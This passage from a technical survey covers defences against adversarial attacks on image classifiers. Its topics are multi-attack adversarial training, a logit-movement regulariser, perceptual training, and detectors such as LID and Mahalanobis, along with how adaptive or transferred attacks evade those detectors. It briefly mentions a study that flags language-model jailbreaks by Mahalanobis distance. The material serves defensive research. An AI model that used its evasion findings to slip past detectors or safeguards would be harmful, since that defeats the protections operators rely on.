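A warp that a person would hardly notice can be a huge change by the ℓ2 measure. If the edge between a black area and a white one moves by half a pixel, each black pixel along the edge turns mid-grey, and its three colour values each change by 0.5. The change to one such pixel alone has an ℓ2 size of 0.87, which is over the budget.

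The recolouring attack (ReColor) applies one colour rule to the whole picture, so all pixels of one shade change to the same new shade. A red truck might become slightly more orange all over.

### What training on ℓ2 attacks covers

Dai and colleagues first trained a WideResNet-28-10 on ℓ2 attacks alone. It classified 69.7% of test pictures correctly under ℓ2 attacks, 44.94% under recolouring and 28.41% under ℓ∞ attacks, but only 2.08% under warping. Its union accuracy over all four types was 1.24%.

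Researchers had known for some years that robustness transfers unevenly between attack types. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran 32 attacks of five types against networks trained on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes of larger photographs. Training on strong warping raised accuracy against strong warping and lowered it against every other type. They could see this only because they tried many budgets for each attack. With a single budget, one type can look harder than another only because the experimenter set its limit higher.

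The same group then built a standard test called ImageNet-UA, which Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) describe in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. It uses six attacks that the defender is supposed to keep out of training: ℓ1 changes (which limit the sum of all the changes), warping, changes to the compressed JPEG form of the picture, and artificial fog, snow and striped "Gabor" noise. For each attack A, a network's score is

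100 × (sum of its accuracies at six budgets) / (sum of the best accuracies that training on A itself achieves at those budgets).

A score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained on the attack. The final score is the average over the six attacks.

An ordinary network scored 14.0. Training on ℓ∞ attacks helped only up to a point. When the training budget rose from 8/255 to 32/255, the network's score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 82.6 to 88.1, but its score on the six held-out attacks fell from 42.2 to 31.8, a decline that testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would have missed.

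The best network trained on ℓ2 attacks scored 50.7. Training on both ℓ2 and the fairly similar ℓ∞ attacks took twice the computing power and raised the score only to 50.9. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of ordinary training pictures and uses no attacks, raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The ℓ2 network scored much higher but lost about ten points of that accuracy.

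### Fine-tuning on the newest attack

The obvious response to a new attack is to fine-tune the existing network, which means training it further on that attack. Dai and colleagues did this for 10 epochs per attack, after 100 epochs of initial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent when each round uses only the newest attack.

| Training so far | Unaltered | ℓ2 | Warping | ℓ∞ | Recolouring | Union of all four |
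|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 1.24 |
| + warping | 80.89 | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 5.87 |
| + ℓ∞ | 87.99 | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.74 |
| + recolouring | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 |

Fine-tuning on warping lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 24 points. Fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks restored those points but removed most of the resistance to warping. After all four rounds, the union accuracy was 2.49%, hardly better than at the start, although the network had trained on every attack in the test.

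Part of the loss is forgetting, which neural networks generally do when they learn tasks one after another. Another part comes from a conflict between the attack types. A network trained on ℓ2 and warping attacks together from the start got 58.65% or 62.17% under ℓ2 attacks, depending on the method. So covering both types lowers ℓ2 accuracy by roughly 8 to 11 points even when the network learns them together, and forgetting accounts for the other 13 to 17.

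Forgetting should be the easier part to fix, because the defender can keep using the programs that generate the old attacks.

### Training on every type at once

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proposed two ways to train on several attack types at once. In both, the defender generates one adversarial example of each known type for each picture. The MAX method trains only on the example with the highest loss, and the AVG method trains on all of them and averages the losses. If four attack types give losses of 0.2, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3 for a picture, MAX minimizes the 2.0 and AVG minimizes the mean, 0.75.

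MAX matches the union accuracy that a defender usually cares about, because an attacker also picks whichever attack works best on each picture. With AVG, good results on three easy attacks can offset a bad result on the fourth. Both methods must generate every attack for every picture, so computation grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for some data, no training method can protect a classifier against two attack types at once. Their example has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the class most of the time. Many weak features, say 10,000, average +0.03 in the positive class and −0.03 in the negative class, with noise of standard deviation 1. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their sum matches the class about 99.9% of the time.

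An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount, which makes them all look like the other class but barely changes the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can't do much to the sum of about 300 weak features. A classifier could resist the ℓ∞ attacker by using the strong feature, or the ℓ1 attacker by using the weak ones.

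No classifier can resist both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 attack. After the ℓ∞ attack, a positive example's strong feature still looks positive, but its weak features look negative. A negative example looks exactly the same after the ℓ1 attack. Whatever the classifier answers, it is wrong about one of them, so its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%.

The conflict between attack types is smaller on real pictures. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained one network on ℓ∞ attacks, which it resisted on 71.0% of test pictures, and another on ℓ1 attacks, which it resisted on 66.2%. A single network would have to beat the ℓ1 specialist against ℓ1 attacks to have a union accuracy above 66.2%. MAX reached 61.1% and AVG 59.4%, so the conflict lowered union accuracy by about five points with MAX.

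Their results on handwritten digits were much worse. Networks trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together seemed to resist all three, but attacks that don't use gradients cut their accuracy to about half. The networks had learned to ignore any pixel darker than a certain threshold. An ℓ1 attacker can push a few pixels past that threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so it doesn't indicate that this would work.

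Union accuracy also covers only attackers who use one type at a time. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network with MAX on ℓ∞ changes and on small rotations and shifts, and its union accuracy was 65.7%. When the attacker combined a smaller rotation with a smaller ℓ∞ change, accuracy fell to 56.0%.

### Penalising movement in the network's outputs

MAX and AVG need every attack in advance. To prepare a network for attacks that the defender doesn't have yet, Dai and colleagues started from a bound on how far apart the losses under two attacks can be. It concerns the logits, the raw scores that a network gives each class before turning them into probabilities. Write h(x) for the logits of picture x, and C₁ and C₂ for the changes that the two attacks allow. If L₁ is the larger of the two average losses, then with probability at least 1 − ρ

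L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ × average over n pictures of [ max over x′ in C₁ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ + max over x′ in C₂ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ] + D.

M₁ is the most the loss can change when the logits move by one unit. D accounts for random variation in the sample and equals M₂ × √(log(2/ρ) / 2n), where M₂ is the largest possible loss. With n = 10,000 pictures, ρ = 0.05 and M₂ = 1, D is about 0.014.

The proof starts by showing that, for any picture, the two losses differ by at most M₁ times the distance between the two sets of attacked logits. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of each set's distance from the unaltered picture's logits. A standard inequality about averages then adds D.

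So if neither attack can move the logits far, the network's losses under the two attacks must be similar. Dai and colleagues add a penalty for such movement to the usual training loss:

loss on the attacked picture + λ × max over x′ in C of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖.

They call this adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, or ALR. It closely resembles the second term of the TRADES loss but measures a plain distance between logits. Here C contains only attacks that the defender already knows.

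The argument's weak point is that the bound has one term for each attack, and the defender can only shrink the term for the known one. Whether the other term shrinks too depends on the network. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, who had earlier used a similar penalty, proved in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) that the two terms are linked for ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and similar attacks when the network's features are linear and none of them is too insensitive. They had no such proof for deep networks, and warned that their bounds could be loose.

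The newer theorem also needs a loss that is bounded and continuous. The usual training loss has no upper limit, and the error rate jumps when the classifier's answer changes, so neither meets this condition. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the penalty, but it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

In the experiment, with λ = 1 and no warped pictures in training, accuracy rose from 2.08% to 48.23% under warping and from 44.94% to 65.46% under recolouring. Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks stayed the same, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by less than two points, to 89.43%. Initial training took 17.17 hours instead of 8.68, although an appendix gives 11.15 and 8.35 hours for networks with identical accuracies.

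The 48.23% figure probably overstates robustness. In another test with λ = 0.5, the penalty raised accuracy under warping only from 0.79% to 17.44%. That test covered twelve attack types, including snow, wood grain and kaleidoscope patterns, and union accuracy over all twelve rose from 0.10% to 5.94%. Another reason for doubt is that Dai and colleagues measured warping with a 20-step gradient search, and the handwritten-digit results show that a network can resist gradient attacks without being robust.

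Random noise can partly replace the attack in the penalty. Penalising the movement that strong random noise causes gave 26.22% accuracy under warping in the twelve-attack test, but lowered accuracy by about three points on both unaltered pictures and ℓ2 attacks. Noise penalties helped only in initial training, and during fine-tuning they lowered union accuracy for many pairs of old and new attacks.

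### The whole sequence, in hours and accuracy

When a new attack arrives, the regularised method fine-tunes the network with the penalty on both the new attack and the old ones. It uses one attack type for each batch of pictures, so it does not have to generate every attack for every picture. It more often picks types on which the network is currently doing badly.

The next table compares CIFAR-10 networks after all four attacks have been introduced. "Random" trains from scratch with one randomly chosen attack type per batch. The hours for fine-tuning cover the initial training and all three updates, while the hours for training from scratch cover only the final network.

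| Method | Total hours | Hours for the last update | Unaltered (%) | Average over attacks (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX from scratch | 61.09 | 61.09 | 84.30 | 54.18 | 37.44 |
| AVG from scratch | 51.55 | 51.55 | 87.77 | 54.50 | 30.39 |
| Random from scratch | 13.15 | 13.15 | 86.32 | 54.27 | 30.76 |
| Fine-tuning with MAX, no penalty | 26.75 | 8.45 | 83.64 | 57.71 | 36.02 |
| Fine-tuning, one type per batch, no penalty | 15.69 | 2.34 | 86.64 | 54.41 | 29.44 |
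| Fine-tuning, one type per batch, with penalty | 26.86 | 3.35 | 87.62 | 58.85 | 34.92 |

The regularised method comes within 2.5 points of MAX's union accuracy in less than half the time. Random sampling takes only 13.15 hours, but a defender who retrained that way after every new attack would need about 43 hours in all and would wait 11 hours or more for each update.

The penalty contributes less than the comparison with MAX suggests, because fine-tuning with MAX and no penalty took the same total time and had a slightly higher union accuracy, 36.02%. The penalty did make the last update quicker, raise accuracy on unaltered pictures by four points and, most importantly, give some protection before the defender had seen the new attack. A defender who expects new attacks often would probably prefer to use the penalty, but one who expects few and cares mainly about the worst case might not.

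On other datasets, the method does clearly worse than training from scratch. On ImageNette, which has ten classes of larger photographs, MAX from scratch had a union accuracy of 55.31%, compared with 42.62% for the regularised method. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small pictures, the figures were 18.74% and 8.11%, and the same fine-tuning without the penalty did better than the regularised method, at 10.57%. Dai and colleagues suspect CIFAR-100 is too hard, since these networks get only 60% to 70% right even on unaltered pictures.

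The choice of first attack also matters a great deal. On ImageNette, a network trained only on ℓ2 attacks had 10.65% accuracy under warping, while one trained only on ℓ∞ attacks had 61.32%. Starting the sequence with ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2 raised the regularised method's final union accuracy there from 42.62% to 51.95%. On CIFAR-10 the same change raised it to 38.24%, slightly above training with MAX from scratch, and fine-tuning with MAX and no penalty reached 41.48%. A defender can't test in advance which first attack will best prepare a network for attacks that nobody has invented, and Dai and colleagues leave the choice as an open question.

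### One broad attack type instead of many

A defender could also try to train on a single attack type wide enough to include most of the others. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to allow every change that a person wouldn't notice. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so they used an existing measure called LPIPS, which compares two pictures by their effects inside a neural network:

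d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖,

where φ(x) is the list of the network's internal activations for picture x, scaled so that no layer dominates. Small warps and colour shifts can have a low LPIPS distance even when many pixel values change. In a study with online workers, the distance matched people's judgements of how visible seven kinds of attack were.

Perceptual adversarial training works like ordinary adversarial training, but its attack searches for the picture with the highest classifier loss within a set LPIPS distance of the original. This search is harder than PGD because a neural network computes the distance. The attack therefore maximises the classifier's loss minus a penalty that applies only when the picture exceeds the limit, and it adjusts the size of the penalty during the search.

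On ImageNet-100, the resulting network had a union accuracy of 32.5% over ℓ2, ℓ∞, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks, without training on any of them. Training on ℓ∞ attacks gave 0.5%, and training on ℓ2 attacks gave 12.3%. The network also classifies every input, whereas confidence-calibrated adversarial training gets some of its protection against unseen attacks by rejecting low-confidence inputs.

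These five attacks are unseen only in a weak sense. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal note that the perceptual attack is stronger than any of them and includes much of what they can do. Training against a wider perceptual attack also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, perceptual training with an LPIPS limit of 0.5 gave 86.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures but a union accuracy of 2.1% over ℓ2, ℓ∞, warping and recolouring. With a limit of 1, union accuracy rose to 27.8%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 71.6%. Adding their own penalty at the smaller limit gave a much better trade-off, with a union accuracy of 24.9% and 85.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

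The perceptual attack is still very hard to resist. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest version cut the accuracy of the most robust ImageNet-100 classifier they studied to 2.4%, with changes that people still found hard to see. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can also put a bright sticker on an object, a change that exceeds the perceptual limit.

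## Image detectors fitted to samples of known attacks

Adversarial training attacks every training picture in every epoch, so a run of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 attacks 10 million pictures. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged, and its builder needs to attack only a few thousand pictures, once. Two image detectors from 2018 use the classifier's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. Each detector reduces each layer's activations to one number, then uses samples of known attacks to set how much each layer counts.

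### How fast a neighbourhood fills up

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, started from a fact about geometry. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in ten dimensions it grows 1,024-fold. So the growth in neighbours shows how many dimensions the data have near a given point. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, estimates this from the distances r₁ to r_k between a picture x and its k nearest neighbours:

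LID(x) = −1 / [ average over i from 1 to k of ln(r_i / r_k) ].

Suppose k is 4 and the distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average logarithm is about −0.59, so the estimate is about 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4, the average is about −0.066 and the estimate is about 15. In a space with many dimensions, neighbours tend to be nearly the same distance away, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface.

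Ordinary pictures vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, so they lie close to a surface with relatively few dimensions. An attack can change every pixel independently, which tends to push the picture off that surface. Its neighbours then come from several classes and lie in many directions, so the estimate of local dimension should rise. Counting neighbours can miss this. In an illustration by Ma and colleagues, a normal point and an adversarial example each had 50 neighbours at the same average distance, but the estimates were 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial example.

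They built the detector like this:

1. Take a batch of 100 ordinary pictures that the classifier gets right.
2. Attack each picture, and also make a copy with random noise of the same size as the attack.
3. Run all 300 pictures through the classifier and record the activations at every layer.
4. At each layer, estimate the LID of every picture from its k nearest neighbours among the 100 ordinary ones.
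5. Repeat for the other batches, then fit a logistic regression to the results, with the attacked pictures labelled as attacks and the ordinary and noisy ones as harmless.

The noisy copies keep the detector from learning to flag any picture with noise in it. If s₁ to s_L are the values at the L layers, the logistic regression computes

suspicion score = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_L s_L,

and chooses the constant b and the weights w so that attacks score high and harmless pictures low. The CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers, counting the input and small steps such as pooling, and the detector read all of them. The last few were the most useful. To score a new picture, the detector compares it with a batch of ordinary training pictures.

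### Distance from the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far a picture's activations are from those typical of any class. For each layer they computed the mean activations μ_c of the training pictures in each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With f(x) for the activations of picture x, the layer's score is

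M(x) = max over c of [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ].

The expression after the minus sign is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the usual variation. If a class has two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 10, a picture that differs from the class mean by 4 in the first feature alone has a squared distance of 16. A picture that differs by 10 in the second feature alone has a squared distance of only 1, although its Euclidean distance from the mean is greater.

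This score is a sensible measure of how unusual a picture is if the activations for each class form a cloud of the same oval shape. Lee and colleagues point out that such clouds would lead to exactly the formula that a classifier's last layer already uses for its probabilities. This doesn't prove that the activations have that shape, but assigning each picture to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the network's own prediction.

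Before scoring a picture, the detector also nudges it slightly in the direction that raises M:

x̂ = x + η × sign(gradient of M with respect to x).

This is the same kind of step as in the panda attack, but here it makes the picture look more normal. In the experiments, it helped separate ordinary pictures from strange ones. The detector takes a score at the end of every block of layers and combines the scores with a logistic regression, as in LID.

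The means and the covariance can be fitted without attack data. *Revisiting JBShield*, a 2026 study of language models, fits its mean and covariance to legitimate prompts alone and flags jailbreaks by their Mahalanobis distance from those prompts. However, the team chose this score after seeing that it separated one family of jailbreaks from legitimate prompts, so attack data still influenced the design.

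### What the attack samples decide

Attack samples set only a few numbers in either image detector.

| Detector | Taken from ordinary pictures | Tuned on attack samples |
|---|---|---|
| LID | The neighbours at each layer | The number of neighbours k, one weight per layer and the constant b |
| Mahalanobis | The class means and covariance at each layer | The size η of the nudge, one weight per layer and the constant b |

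That makes 28 numbers for the CIFAR-10 network of Ma and colleagues. They fitted these numbers on 80% of the correctly classified test pictures, or about 6,800, along with an attacked and a noisy version of each. Lee and colleagues used 10% of the test pictures, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and chose η from eleven values between 0 and 0.2.

These few numbers can greatly affect how much the detector catches. Lee and colleagues also used their detector to spot unfamiliar pictures, and in one test they showed a CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of house numbers. At a 5% false-positive rate, the last layer's score without a nudge caught 54.5% of the photographs. With the nudge and layer weights tuned on a sample of house numbers, the detector caught 96.4%. The AUROC rose much less, from 0.939 to 0.991.

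A defender often won't have a sample of the unfamiliar images, so the detector was also tuned on adversarial examples. It then caught 75.8% of the house-number images. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the same change in tuning data lowered the detection rate from 91.9% to 41.9%. The class means and covariance didn't change, so the whole drop came from the tuned parameters.

### Fitted to one attack, tested on others

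Both teams then fitted their detectors to the one-step attack, which turned the panda into a gibbon, and tested them on other attacks. The repeated attack takes that step many times. DeepFool looks for the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes, and the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a very small change that fools the network. Lee and colleagues tested both detectors on the same networks, and the table gives the AUROC for a ResNet, a common type of image network. SVHN is the collection of house numbers, which was also used here to train the classifier.

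| Data and attack | LID, fitted to this attack | LID, fitted to one-step | Mahalanobis, fitted to this attack | Mahalanobis, fitted to one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, repeated | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 0.885 | 0.719 | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.822 | 0.775 | 0.958 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100, repeated | 0.969 | 0.558 | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-100, DeepFool | 0.720 | 0.632 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
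| CIFAR-100, Carlini-Wagner | 0.787 | 0.750 | 0.918 | 0.910 |
| SVHN, repeated | 0.907 | 0.849 | 0.972 | 0.954 |
| SVHN, DeepFool | 0.924 | 0.673 | 0.957 | 0.722 |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 0.882 | 0.766 | 0.922 | 0.867 |

Fitting to the wrong attack lowered the AUROC by about 0.11 for LID and 0.03 for Mahalanobis, averaged over these nine cases and nine more on a second network. Mahalanobis may have lost less because its class means and covariance summarise the whole training set, while LID estimates come from the neighbours in a batch of 100 pictures. Some losses were much larger than the average. Against DeepFool on SVHN, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.722.

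Ma and colleagues got somewhat better results for LID on their own CIFAR-10 network. When LID was fitted to the one-step attack, its AUROC against a Carlini-Wagner-style attack was 0.933, compared with 0.989 when it was fitted to that attack. Its AUROC on the one-step attack was only 0.824, so an attack that is hard to detect can still be useful for fitting. But they chose k by its average AUROC over all five of their attacks, and the transfer test appears to use the same k, so the "unseen" attacks had already influenced the detector.

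A detector fitted to one attack can also rate another attack as less suspicious than ordinary pictures. Ma and colleagues tested an older detector that switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the network's output varies. One-step fooling examples tend to lie near the boundary between classes, so their outputs vary a lot, and the detector fitted to them learned to treat high variation as suspicious. A repeated attack that ran for a fixed 50 steps pushed pictures so far into the wrong class that their outputs varied less than those of ordinary pictures. The detector's AUROC on this attack was 0.027, far worse than guessing. When they fitted the detector to the 50-step attack, the AUROC was 0.973. The measurement separated the attack from ordinary pictures equally well both times, but the first fit gave it a weight with the wrong sign.

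Lee and colleagues saw a similar reversal in a detector that combined the network's confidence in its answer with an estimate of how densely training pictures surround the input. On one CIFAR-10 network, the detector's AUROC against the repeated attack was 0.968 when it was fitted to samples of that attack and 0.031 when it was fitted to samples of the one-step attack.

All the attacks in the table make small changes to many pixels, so they count as one attack type in this report. They differ mainly in how they search for those changes. Neither team tested warping or recolouring.

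### An independent comparison

Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight published detectors under the same conditions. For LID, they fitted a new detector to each attack and tested it on other pictures altered by the same attack. Across 18 combinations of attack and budget on CIFAR-10, LID detected an average of 67.1% of the altered pictures that fooled the classifier, with an average false-positive rate of 10.0%.

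The false-positive rate depended heavily on the attack used for fitting. The detector flagged nothing when it was fitted to PGD attacks with an ℓ1 limit of 5. When it was fitted to the same attack with a limit of 10, it flagged 48.2% of attacks and 24.7% of ordinary pictures. Logistic regression can't separate attacks from ordinary pictures well if the two groups overlap, so a defender who needs a particular false-positive rate still has to set the threshold separately, on ordinary pictures.

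They also made the attacks on a substitute network and then used them against the original. The substitute had nearly the same design, with one extra layer that randomly switches off units during training. LID caught 94.4% of PGD attacks with a limit of 8/255 when they were made on the original network, but 2.8% when they were made on the substitute. Detection of DeepFool rose from 63.6% to 88.4%. Repeated attacks probably leave especially strong traces in the network whose gradients they follow, and a detector fitted to those traces misses attacks that fool the same network without leaving them.

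Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, had already found that LID was ineffective against fooling examples made using another network. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker without access to a company's classifier is likely to train a substitute. The defender can add such attacks to the fitting data, but has to guess which substitutes attackers will use.

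Another detector in the comparison, NSS, doesn't look at the network at all. It computes 18 statistics of how brightness varies between neighbouring pixels, which follow regular patterns in natural photographs. Aldahdooh and colleagues fitted it only to PGD attacks, with six budgets from about 8/255 to half the full colour range. On CIFAR-10 it gave these results:

| Pictures | Share flagged |
|---|---|
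| One-step attack, limit 16/255 | 99.9% |
| PGD, limit 16/255 per colour value | 93.2% |
| PGD, limit 8/255 per colour value | 57.1% |
| Rotations and shifts | 31.7% |
| PGD, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | 13.7% |
| PGD, ℓ1 limit 10 | 8.0% |
| An attack that uses only the network's outputs (SA) | 1.5% |
| Ordinary pictures | 6.6% |

This detector rated images from the attack in the second-to-last row as less suspicious than ordinary photographs. Even PGD, the method used for fitting, mostly went undetected under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit. An attack's name is therefore a poor guide to whether the fitting samples effectively covered it, because the limit, the budget and the network under attack also matter.

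NIC, a detector fitted without any attack samples, beat LID on the same 18 combinations, even though LID was fitted to samples from each attack. NIC models how ordinary pictures activate each layer and how those activations carry over to the next, and flags anything that doesn't fit. Its detection rate was 78.7%, with a false-positive rate of 10.1%. However, it needs separate models for every layer and slows the classifier down. Aldahdooh and colleagues recommend more work on detectors that need no attack samples, because there is no limit to the number of attack methods.

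### Five samples each of seven types

A defender who collects attack samples has to choose between many examples of one attack and a few examples of several. Moayeri and Feizi (2021) tested this choice in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* with SimCat, a detector they designed to learn from very little data.

SimCat works without the classifier. It passes each picture through SimCLR, a separate network trained without labels to recognise when two altered pictures come from the same photograph. SimCLR turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, and SimCat fits one weight to each of them plus a constant. SimCLR stays fixed, so fitting is quick. On pictures of house numbers, SimCat detected PGD attacks with 77.3% accuracy after fitting to two attacked pictures and their originals, where guessing gives 50%. Fifty pairs gave 94.2%.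 When the numbers came from a network trained on labelled photographs instead, two pairs gave only about 62%, so much of SimCat's accuracy with few examples comes from SimCLR.

The test on unseen attacks used ImageNet photographs and eight attacks, including warping, recolouring, changes to the compressed JPEG form and the perceptual attacks of Laidlaw and colleagues. Each detector was either trained on one attack and tested on the other seven, or trained on seven and tested on the one left out.

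| Attacks in the training data | Attack samples in total | Average accuracy on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One, with 100 samples | 100 | 64.7% |
| Seven, with 5 samples each | 35 | 66.5% |
| Seven, with 20 samples each | 140 | 71.1% |

The broader set did slightly better with about a third as many samples, though the gap of 1.8 points is small enough that chance could explain some of it. More samples also helped, as increasing the broader set from 5 samples of each attack to 20 added 4.6 points and widened the gap to 6.4.

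Training on a variety of attacks has an advantage because a set of seven is likely to include one similar to the eighth. When the ℓ2 version of PGD was the unseen attack, for example, the training data included the ℓ∞ version. Without a sufficiently similar example, detection can fail, as it did for the Carlini-Wagner attack. A detector trained on the other seven attacks had 51.5% accuracy against it with 5 samples of each and 51.1% with 20, about the same as guessing.

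The choice of attacks to train on also matters. Detectors trained on 100 samples of JPEG attacks had an average accuracy of 50.2% on the other attacks, so the training did not carry over. Yet a detector trained on 20 samples of each of the other seven attacks recognised JPEG attacks with 79.4% accuracy. Training on a perceptual attack carried over best, perhaps because those attacks can combine many kinds of change. A defender who can collect 100 samples should therefore probably draw them from several different attacks, including some that combine many kinds of change if possible.

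None of these detectors would be usable alone in a service where attacks are rare. The test had equal numbers of attacked and ordinary pictures, so 71.1% accuracy means the miss rate and the false-positive rate average about 29%. If both were 29%, a service with 100 attacks among a million requests would get about 290,000 false alarms.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

The attacks discussed so far were designed only to fool the classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed, even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade the detector.

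All ten detectors failed against an attacker who knew them completely. Five made the attacker's task no harder, three forced slightly larger changes to the picture, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits. An attacker who knew only a detector's general design could train a substitute and reuse the attacks made on it against the real detector.

Some of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested were neural networks trained directly on fooling examples, so they are the most similar to the detectors in this section. On handwritten digits, two of them caught at least 98% of strong attacks designed without regard to them. Attacks designed to evade them succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of ordinary pictures, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. Carlini and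 Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had thought were inherent in fooling examples were only properties of the attacks those researchers had tried.

Ma and colleagues published their detector, LID, after this study and tested it with their own adaptive attack, which failed on at least 95.7% of pictures. Carlini and Wagner had warned, however, that the most obvious way to aim an attack at a detector often makes the detector look much stronger than it is. Aldahdooh and colleagues list LID among the detectors that later researchers circumvented.

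One response is to train the detector on attacks that target it. Moayeri and Feizi found that an adaptive attack reduced the share of fooling examples that SimCat caught to 39.3%. They then repeatedly generated such attacks and refitted the detector each time, which raised the share to 71.7%. This took about fifteen minutes and 25 original samples per attack type. However, they trained and tested on the same adaptive attack, so the result doesn't show how the detector would do against a different one. The defender also needs an attack generator again, which removes much of the simplicity of working from a fixed collection of samples.

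### A slow classifier inside every robust detector

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if computing time doesn't matter, the best detector can withstand distance-limited attacks at most twice as large as those the best classifier can withstand.

Take a classifier with a detector attached, so that it either gives a label or rejects the picture. Call it robust at distance ε on a picture x with correct label y if two things hold:

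- It accepts x and labels it y.
- For every picture within ε of x, it either rejects the picture or labels it y.

One can turn this system into a classifier that never rejects a picture. If the system accepts a picture z, the classifier returns the system's label. If the system rejects z, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and returns that picture's label.

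This new classifier is robust at distance ε/2 on x. To see why, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get z. The search can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts it. Now let u be whichever accepted picture the classifier uses, possibly z itself. By the triangle inequality,

distance(x, u) ≤ distance(x, z) + distance(z, u) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So u is within ε of x, and the system accepts u. By assumption, every accepted picture within ε of x has the label y. The new classifier therefore returns y, which completes the proof.

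Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many by finding the nearest valid message.

The search would take far too long for a deep network, so this isn't a practical way to build classifiers. But it uses the detector unchanged and does all the extra computation when a new picture arrives, so the defender needs no additional training pictures. That matters because, as Schmidt and colleagues showed, robust classification can require many more training examples however much computing power is available. If a detector trained on 50,000 pictures is robust, the same 50,000 pictures are enough for an equally robust classifier at half the distance.

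This gives a simple check on published results. To turn them into a claim about robustness, Tramèr used the bound

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − error rate on ordinary pictures − miss rate − false-positive rate.

A CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 had an error rate of 5%, a miss rate of at most 19% and a false-positive rate of at most 20%. Those rates imply that a classifier could reach at least 56% robust accuracy at half the distance. The best such classifier he knew of had 10%.

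Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had managed to build, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Both detectors from 2018 were among the 12:

| Detector | Data | Robust accuracy implied at half the distance | Best classifier at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Handwritten digits | At least 99% | 72% |
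| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | At least 81% | 59% |

The Mahalanobis figure is for changes of up to 10/255, and it would still be a record. The record-setting classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues, from two years later, reached only 73.71% at the smaller limit of 8/255.

It is much more likely that the detectors aren't that robust. Most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. Designers could reply that they never claimed to stop every attack within the distance limit. That would remove the contradiction, but the detectors' good results would then apply only to attackers who use the tested methods.

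A more technical objection is that the proof gives a slow classifier, and slow classifiers can perhaps be much more robust than fast ones. Researchers have constructed artificial problems where this is true. Tramèr doubts that it explains results on photographs, partly because people recognise slightly altered pictures quickly, and partly because the slow classifier can use its extra time only after training. The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a sticker, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't obey it, so the result doesn't apply to detectors for stickers.

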